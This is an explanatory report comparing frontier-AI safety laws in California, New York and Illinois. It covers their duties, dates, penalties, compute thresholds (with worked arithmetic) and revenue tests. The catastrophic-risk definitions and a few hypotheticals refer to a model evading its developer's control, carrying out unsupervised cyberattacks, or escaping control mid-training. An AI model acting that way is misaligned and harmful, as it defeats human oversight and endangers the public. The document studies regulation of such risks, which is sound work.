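# State Reporting Duties and Penalties for Large Frontier AI Developers: California, New York and Illinois

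## The three state laws and how they came about

California, New York and Illinois each have a law that makes the developers of the most compute-intensive AI models publish safety documents and report risks and incidents to the state. When a large developer fails to do so, the state's attorney general can sue it for a civil penalty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois Act) take effect on 1 January 2027, except for two duties in the Illinois Act that start a year later. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois as the third state to enact such a law, though a fourth may have followed by December.

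### The basic terms

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its outputs. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. All three states set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips working together would need a little under four months.

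A frontier model is a general-purpose model above that threshold. The acts call a general-purpose model a "foundation model" and define it as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

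The attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, who sues on the state's behalf and is elected in all three states. A civil penalty is money that a court or agency orders a violator to pay to the state. It requires no criminal conviction and differs from damages, which go to the person harmed.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three acts share one definition of catastrophic risk, nearly word for word. It stands in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the California act, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with a frontier model (building, storing, using or deploying it) will play a material part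 in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
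- evade the control of its developer or user.

The exclusions narrow this further. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusions also cover lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Separate clauses exclude falls in share value from the property damage total, so a $5 billion drop in a company's market value caused by a model would not count.

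Whether a risk counts as catastrophic depends on the kind of conduct involved as well as the number of deaths. Suppose a model running unattended breaks into a power company's control system, and sixty patients on home ventilators die in the blackout. A foreseeable and material risk of such an event is a catastrophic risk, because an unsupervised cyberattack would have killed more than 50 people in one incident. If a human hacker directed the model at every step, the same deaths would probably fall outside the definition, because the model was supervised, did not help with any listed weapon and did not escape anyone's control. However, the acts do not define "meaningful" oversight, and a court might read the word strictly.

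The single-incident rule may also exclude large total losses. If a model committed ten thousand frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that each fraud was a separate incident and that none came near the threshold.

Some summaries of these laws give the wrong numbers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), lists a threshold of 100 people and an additional test of $100 million in compute costs for New York. Both figures come from the original RAISE bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The rewritten act sets the threshold at "more than fifty people" and has no spending test.

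### From a veto to three statutes

The three laws followed a failed California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms and to keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the attorney general sue over violations. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

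Newsom then turned to a group of academic experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report favoured transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. SB 53 follows the report closely, and its opening findings credit the working group with "sound principles for policy". Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

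His complaint about size would also apply to SB 53, which still selects models by training compute. According to the copy in AGORA, the legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and may then require another law, and the act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. A size test is also easier to defend in a law that requires companies to produce documents than in one that would have imposed a duty of care on them.

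New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the original RAISE bill in June 2025. Besides requiring reporting, that bill barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set maximum penalties ten times as high as the current ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after negotiating a rewrite with lawmakers. They used a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill and the legislature passes the agreed changes in its next session. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

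The New York State Senate's amending bill repeals the whole article that the original RAISE bill created and replaces it with one largely in California's words, including the finding that the state is "leading the world" in AI innovation. The new article drops the ban on releasing dangerous models. New York's main additions are a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a registration duty, and an office in the Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules. The Senate's print of the bill dates from 8 January 2026, and Wiley's account of the signed law matches it on the main points.

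Illinois was the last of the three states to pass its law, though it moved the fastest. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill sat idle from April 2025 until May 2026, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed four amendments between the 11th and the 21st. The bill had sponsors from both parties, and it passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, says that later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the organisation Secure AI, the AI developer Anthropic and the state's emergency agency. Most of those concerns were about the independent audit, which only Illinois requires. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026.

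### Reporting, liability and licensing

A legislature worried about catastrophic risk can broadly do three things: make developers pay for harm (liability), require them to get permission before they train or release a model (licensing), or require them to disclose what they know and do (reporting). The backers of SB 1047 wanted a legal duty of care that the state could enforce. Its opponents feared that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models, and many argued that Congress should set such rules instead.

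Reporting duties had advantages for both the government and developers. SB 53's findings justify them on the grounds that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, that not all of them report consistently or fully enough, and that the government needs timely information if dangerous capabilities emerge. A duty to publish costs little for a company that already publishes such documents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers with compliance programmes for California and New York that the Illinois law will require no significant new spending for more than a year.

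Because of the compromise, none of the three acts sets a safety standard for the models themselves. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for departing from that framework. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which the act encourages through publicity but does not directly require.

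All three acts leave existing rights and remedies intact. The New York and Illinois acts also state that they create no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue under them but may still sue under ordinary law. In those two states, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement somewhat resembles licensing, but neither act lets the agency refuse a complete statement because it thinks the model is unsafe.

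The remaining opposition is mostly about who should regulate. Levi and colleagues at Skadden note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers. The administration has pressed for a single federal regime instead of a patchwork of state laws. At the signing, Pritzker replied that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation themselves but had so far been unwilling, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

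### Who owes what, and from when

The table lists the main duties. "Agency" means the body that receives the reports: the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom; public or confidential | By when | California | New York | Illinois |
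|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Public, on the developer's website | Review yearly; publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2028 |
| Transparency report: basic facts about the model | All frontier developers | Public, on the developer's website | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 |
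| Transparency report: summaries of risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Public, in the same report | Same | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Agency; confidential | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Agency, and in Illinois also the attorney general; exempt from public-records requests | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 |
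| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police; no confidentiality rule of its own | 24 hours | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 |
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Agency, which publishes a list of filers without their contact details | Before operating in the state; renew every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois, and sooner after a material change | None | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 |
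| Anonymous internal channel for safety staff | Large frontier developers | Employees who handle critical safety risks; inside the company | Monthly update to the person who reported | 1 Jan 2026 | None | 1 Jan 2027 |
| Independent audit | Large frontier developers | Redacted report to the public, the agency and the attorney general | Yearly; publish within 30 days of receiving the report | None | None | 1 Jan 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |

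Law firms have described the Illinois date for transparency reports in ways that point to different years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* lists the framework, the transparency reports, the incident reports and the disclosure statement in a sentence that opens with "beginning January 1, 2028", so a reader could take the date to apply to all four. Morrison Foerster attaches 2028 only to the framework and the audit. Local radio added to the confusion by reporting that lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

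The text of the Illinois act supports Morrison Foerster. Section 10(a), on the framework, opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028", and Section 10(d), on the audit, opens similarly. But Section 10(c), on transparency reports, has no date, so it takes effect with the act itself on 1 January 2027, the default date set in Section 99.

The Illinois law does not settle whether a large developer without a frontier AI framework must summarise its risk assessments in a 2027 transparency report. The report must summarise the assessments that the developer conducted "pursuant to" its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. A developer that already has one for California or New York can summarise the assessments it made under that framework. A developer without one could argue that it has nothing to summarise. The rest of the report is due in either case. A company that releases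 a new frontier model in Illinois on 1 March 2027 must publish its transparency report by that day, ten months before the state requires a framework.

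## Counting training compute to see which models are covered

A company must file these reports only if it uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. It can estimate the total from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two methods should roughly agree. The example below applies both to one model, using invented inputs.

### Two ways to do the arithmetic

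Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. The usual estimate is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the formula then counts only these active parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 (400 billion) active parameters on 3 × 10^13 (30 trillion) tokens. The run takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations, 28% short of the threshold. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces the attempts that score well. If this takes another 4 × 10^25 operations, the total is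 1.12 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model.

The hardware method uses a different formula:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose the developer ran 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. The total is again 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

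The answer depends heavily on utilisation, which outsiders seldom know. The table varies utilisation while keeping the chips and the duration fixed, and adds the same 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in each case.

| Utilisation in the first run | First run | With reinforcement learning | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.4 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.12 × 10^26 | Yes |
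| 50% | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.30 × 10^26 | Yes |

A regulator could not tell whether the law covered this model just from knowing how many chips the developer had rented and for how long, but the developer could tell from its own logs. The developer cannot lower the count by using less precise numbers, which many chips process faster, because the acts count all "integer or floating-point operations" equally, whatever their precision.

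Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, uses both methods when developers publish enough detail. Otherwise, it often estimates a language model's compute from its scores on standard tests. When Epoch checked this approach on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 operations and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. If estimates can be off by a factor of up to 2.2 in either direction, the estimate for a model exactly at the threshold could fall anywhere between 4.5 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26.

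### What the definitions count

The definition of a frontier model is the same in all three states. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise reads the California total as cumulative. (Text copied from the Illinois act can lose its superscript and give the threshold as "1026", which would cover practically every model ever made.)

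Reinforcement learning is harder to count than ordinary training. The model produces many attempts at each task before the software adjusts any weights, and producing them also takes operations. Suppose that half of the 4 × 10^25 operations in the example went into generating attempts. A developer that counted only the adjustments would get a total of 9.2 × 10^25 and conclude that its model was exempt. But counting both stages seems the better reading, because the acts include "computing" for reinforcement learning without dividing it into stages.

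None of the acts mentions failed runs. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations on a run that fails, discards the weights, and then uses 8 × 10^25 on a fresh run that produces the model it releases, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The developer would probably be right to leave out the failed run, because the definition concerns the computing power used to train the particular model, and the discarded run contributed nothing to that model's weights. If the developer had instead restarted from weights saved partway through the failed run, the operations up to that point should count, since the released model builds on them.

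It is less clear whether the total includes computing used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters would use 8 × 10^24 operations to write 10 trillion tokens. That would push a developer whose total was otherwise 9.5 × 10^25 over the threshold. The developer could argue that the training run begins only when training begins, and the state could reply that this computing was "for" the run. The EU's AI Act avoids this dispute because one of its recitals expressly includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute.

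Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE bill, would have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour for a chip that achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. At that price, the clause would have covered distilled models trained with less than a twenty-fifth of the compute that the current threshold requires.

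The rewritten act has no such clause, and neither do the California and Illinois acts. A distilled model is a new model rather than a modification of the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, so the larger model's compute probably does not count towards its total. This matters most when a company trains on the outputs of someone else's frontier model, since that company may have no duties under the acts. A developer that distils its own frontier model is already a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the smaller model.

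### When a developer becomes covered

The California and New York definitions of a frontier developer depend on whether "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) gives the wording that takes effect in January, which matches California's. A company that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore covered from the first day. A company that planned 8 × 10^25 operations but later decided to extend the run past the threshold would be covered from the time of that decision.

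The model itself may not be covered so early. A frontier model is one that the developer "trained", in the past tense, with more than 10^26 operations, and the duty to report incidents applies to incidents involving frontier models. If a model planned for 2 × 10^26 operations escaped its developer's control and injured someone when training had reached 6 × 10^25, the developer could argue that no frontier model yet existed, so there was nothing to report. The state would answer that the definition of a developer includes people who have only begun to train a frontier model, so it plainly treats an unfinished model as one. The state's reading fits the act as a whole better, but the wording is open to dispute.

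Illinois omits the clause about intention from its definition of a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of the other two states, and most do, but this one differs slightly. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power ..." the threshold. This includes people who have only started training, which suggests that plans count in Illinois too. But without an express mention of intention, a developer has more room to argue that it is not covered until the total passes 10^26.

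### A firm that modifies someone else's model

The difference in wording matters more for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. Suppose a large company releases an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. A small firm then spends 10^24 operations fine-tuning it for chemistry research and releases the result. At the price assumed above, the fine-tuning would cost about $1.4 million.

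The modified model has a cumulative total of 3.01 × 10^26 operations, so it seems to be a frontier model in all three states. But the small firm is probably not a frontier developer under the California and New York definitions, which depend on how much computing power "the person" has used or intends to use. This firm used a hundredth of the threshold. It could be covered only if a court counted the larger company's operations as the small firm's own, which is hard to reconcile with the words "the person".

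In Illinois, the answer depends on what the phrase "using computing power" modifies. If it describes the person's own training, the small firm used too little computing power and is exempt. If it describes the frontier model, the firm has trained a model that meets the specification, so it is covered and would have to produce a transparency report and any incident reports. The first reading is more natural, but a cautious firm would not rely on it without guidance from the state.

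The California wording can also leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. If the first company had stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and the second had added 2 × 10^24, the model's total would be 1.01 × 10^26, above the threshold. But neither company would have exceeded the threshold itself, so nobody would have to file a report.

### The case for counting compute

A compute threshold lets a developer tell before training whether the law will apply, because training at this scale requires booking chips and setting a budget months ahead. A test of what the model can do gives an answer only after training, and the answer depends on how hard the testers tried. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the state's yearly review of the definitions must aim for ones that people can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify.

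Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on verification. The total is hard to dispute once someone has the logs, but companies don't have to include it in the transparency report, which requires facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. An outsider who suspects that a company has wrongly treated itself as exempt must therefore rely on estimates like Epoch's.

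Compute is also somewhat related to danger, because models trained with more of it tend to perform better on tests of ability. This makes it a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on their use in regulation, lists "initial filter" as a function of such thresholds and discusses capability tests and risk estimates as alternative measures. The state acts partly follow this pattern, since large developers above the threshold must then assess the risks of their models, but no one has to assess a model below it, however capable it is.

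### Why the same number catches less over time

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example, at 40% utilisation, would need 145 days to train the original model and 16 days to train its equivalent two years later. The later model would be exempt in all three states even though it was just as capable.

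How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models, which may have new abilities, then it matters less that older abilities become cheaper to train. SB 53's findings suggest this aim, since they refer to tracking the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. But some dangers do not shrink when better models appear. A model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon is as dangerous in 2028 as in 2026, and by 2028 many more companies could afford to train one.

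One possible remedy is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts the count for gains in efficiency. With a ninefold gain, 1.1 × 10^25 operations would again count as about 10^26. But someone would have to decide how large the gain has been, and developers could dispute that figure far more easily than a count of operations.

None of the state definitions counts operations spent on answering users. This leaves a gap in the law, because a developer can improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason at length, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses such methods. Those figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

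Ansari also reports three ways other researchers have found to get around a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model into a larger one. The state acts count compute cumulatively, which should catch some of this when a single developer does all the work. This is less effective when one company builds on another's model, as the open-weight example showed. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds help identify models that may be highly capable, but cannot govern what happens after training. That seems true of the state laws too, whose threshold is better at identifying the leading developers than at identifying every dangerous model.

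### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch's mid-2025 list contains 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations. Only two have a numerical estimate above 10^26. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and rates that estimate as high-precision. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but labels that estimate speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That range includes the threshold, so it is uncertain whether the model would be covered. Epoch gives no figure for several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

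The number has probably grown a good deal since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its central projection rises to 235 by 2030. These projections count all versions built on one training run as a single model, but each substantially modified version needs its own transparency report, so the states may receive more reports than the projected number of models.

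Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 45 and 148 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. They also considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. This would capture a much steadier number of models each year and keep the law focused on the frontier. However, a developer could no longer be sure in advance whether it was covered, because a rival's larger run might raise the threshold.

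These forecasts and the argument from efficiency support opposite changes to the threshold. A legislature would raise it to limit the growing number of covered models but lower it to keep covering models with dangerous abilities as those abilities take less compute to develop, so no single threshold can address both concerns for long.

Outsiders have little evidence of how much computing went into training the leading closed models of 2026, whose weights are not public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers across research, training and serving users, but not how much went into any one model. A company with the equivalent of a million chips of the kind in the example could, at 40% utilisation, perform 10^26 operations in about three days. That capacity would easily be enough to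 cross the threshold with a given model, but it would not show that the company had done so.

### The European and former federal thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses "systemic risk", and it places extra duties on the model's provider. The invented model would have passed this threshold well before reinforcement learning began. If its developer had stopped at 7.2 × 10^25, the model would have been exempt in all three states but still presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU.

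The European threshold also allows exceptions. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it because of what the model can do. The state acts allow neither, so they cover a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations even if it is harmless, but not one trained with 9 × 10^25, however dangerous it is.

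For companies that modify other people's models, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a clearer rule than any of the states. A modifier generally becomes the provider of the new model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The small chemistry firm used a third of one per cent, so it would be far below that threshold. For an original trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, about where California's wording would also start to cover the modifier. The European threshold is proportionally lower for smaller originals, while California's is fixed.

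The states took their threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any of the three states had passed its law.

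The order also had a much lower threshold, of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. The states did not copy it. Their laws would usually not cover such a specialised model, however much compute its training used, because a frontier model must be trained on a broad data set and designed for general output. A company could train a model only on viral genomes with 2 × 10^26 operations and still argue that it had not built a frontier model.

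## Revenue or spending as the test of a large developer

Most of the duties in the three acts apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue. Earlier bills in California and New York instead based the test on how much a developer spent on training. The change exempts some companies from the heavier duties and subjects others to them.

### How the $500 million test works

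*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a large developer as one whose gross revenues, together with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The rewritten RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same words.

Neither text defines "gross revenues". In ordinary accounting, the term means income from customers before the company subtracts its costs. A company that takes in $600 million is therefore above the threshold even if it loses $3 billion, while one that raises $5 billion from investors but sells almost nothing is below it, because investment is not revenue. The income need not come from AI or from customers in the state, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have to count its grocery sales.

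An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. This covers parent companies, subsidiaries, sister companies and individuals. If one person owns both a small AI lab and a shipping company with $2 billion in revenue, the shipping revenue counts towards the lab's total. The acts do not define "control". A majority shareholder clearly has it, but it is arguable whether a cloud company with a 30% stake, a board seat and a veto over major decisions does. The question matters only when the developer's own revenue is below $500 million.

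The preceding calendar year runs from January to December, whatever financial year the company uses. News reports about AI companies often give annualised revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which can overstate what a fast-growing company earned over the calendar year. A company that earned $60 million in December 2027 has annualised revenue of $720 million, but if it earned only $400 million over the whole year, it is not a large frontier developer in 2028.

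California and New York give a company no grace period after it qualifies as a large frontier developer. Suppose a lab's 2027 revenue reaches $470 million by the end of November and $502 million by the end of December. The lab becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and must have a published framework that day, although its accountants may not finish the December figures until late January. In New York, it also needs a disclosure statement on file before it can lawfully continue developing or operating its model in the state. Illinois allows a newly qualifying developer 90 days, but only before the audit duty begins. A lab approaching $500 million would be wise to prepare its documents during the autumn.

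A purchase can change a lab's status mid-year. If a conglomerate with revenue of $20 billion in 2026 buys a lab on 1 June 2027, the lab probably becomes a large frontier developer that day, because the conglomerate is now its affiliate and had the revenue in the preceding year. The definition does not limit affiliates to companies that were already affiliated with the lab in 2026, though the lab could argue that only those should count.

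### What changes at $500 million

A frontier developer below the threshold must provide the basic transparency report, incident reports and urgent warnings, but none of the other filings. California and New York also prohibit it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. California also forbids all frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers, and requires them to tell safety staff about their rights.

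A developer that crosses the revenue or spending threshold takes on the framework, the risk summaries and the other duties of large developers described earlier. In California and New York, it must also not make materially false statements about whether it follows its framework, and in New York it must pay a share of the cost of running the new office. Civil penalties for reporting failures apply only to large developers, so the laws do little to enforce smaller developers' duties.

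A company that becomes a large developer does not have to add risk summaries for models it has already released, because that duty arises only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. But its framework must cover all its frontier models.

### The spending tests in the earlier bills

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Newsom vetoed that year, had no revenue test. It covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a company could not avoid coverage by using its own, cheaper chips.

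The bill also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then counted as the developer. This would have made it clearer than the current acts do whether a firm that modifies someone else's model counts as its developer.

Opponents had complained that a compute threshold alone would cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper, so legislators added the $100 million test. At the price assumed earlier, $2 an hour for a chip that achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. Any model above the compute threshold then also costs more than $100 million, so the added test excludes no models. If the price falls to $1 an hour, the same run costs $69 million, and the bill would have covered only models above about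 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

The original RAISE bill used nearly the same test. In the New York State Senate's final print, "compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run at average published cloud prices in the United States. Failed runs, early experiments and the cost of serving users did not count. A frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, but $5 million was enough for a model distilled from one that did. A large developer was a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

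The $100 million total was an extra condition only for companies that distilled models, because a company with a full-scale frontier model had already spent that much on one training run. A company that made one distilled model for $6 million would have had a frontier model without being a large developer. It would have reached the total only with its seventeenth such model.

An earlier print by the New York State Senate put the $5 million floor in the definition of a large developer rather than that of a frontier model. A company that already qualified as large would therefore have had to prepare the full set of documents for every distilled model, even one that cost $50,000. Moving the floor to the definition of a frontier model removed that burden.

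### Three companies under both tests

The table compares three invented companies, none of which has a distilled model. A start-up has $50 million in revenue and spends $2 billion a year on computing, including one training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. A software company has $600 million in revenue and one model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A small lab controlled by a conglomerate with $20 billion in revenue has $10 million in revenue of its own and one model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The table shows the cost of each run at $2 and at $1 per chip-hour.

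| Company | Revenue with affiliates | Cost of the run at $2 / $1 an hour | Large under the current acts? | Covered by the spending tests at $2? | At $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | $694 million / $347 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software company | $600 million | $167 million / $83 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conglomerate's lab | Over $20 billion | $153 million / $76 million | Yes | Yes | No |

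The start-up does not meet the current test, although its model took more than four times as much compute as either of the others. It must publish a short transparency report and report incidents, but it does not need a framework or have to send the state internal-use summaries. It could remain outside the test for years if investors kept funding it. Both earlier bills would have covered it in full.

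The software company and the conglomerate's lab stop counting as large developers under the spending tests once computing becomes cheap enough. For the software company, that means a price below $1.20 an hour. Under the current acts, their status does not depend on the price of computing.

A company could also have escaped the spending tests by dividing its budget among smaller models. The start-up could have spent its $2 billion on twenty models of 7 × 10^25 operations, at about $97 million each, and neither bill would have applied. The current acts would not apply either, because none of those models reaches 10^26 operations.

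The affiliate rule makes it harder for companies to stay under the threshold by dividing the work among themselves. The original RAISE bill had no such rule, so two subsidiaries of one conglomerate could each have spent $60 million on distilled models without either reaching $100 million. New York would have had to argue that they were a single "person", which the bill defined to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Under the revenue test, the state only has to show that the companies are under common control.

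### Why the legislatures changed the test

SB 53 originally set its revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase to $500 million among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments gave smaller frontier developers a less demanding transparency report and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill when the committee heard it in September 2025, while Anthropic supported it.

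The act's findings also give a reason of principle, which is to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. A revenue test helps to spare smaller companies, since a company with $500 million in sales can afford to employ people to write and maintain a framework. It is less suited to tracking the frontier, because the start-up in the table is also at the frontier, and a company that can pay $694 million for one training run can afford compliance staff too.

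New York changed its test for a large developer to be consistent with California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition with California's revenue threshold, which narrowed the group that owes the additional duties. A company that operates in both states can now use one test.

### The case for regulating companies

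There is a wider debate about whether a law should regulate the company, using a test such as revenue, or the model, using a test such as compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the company. Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one.

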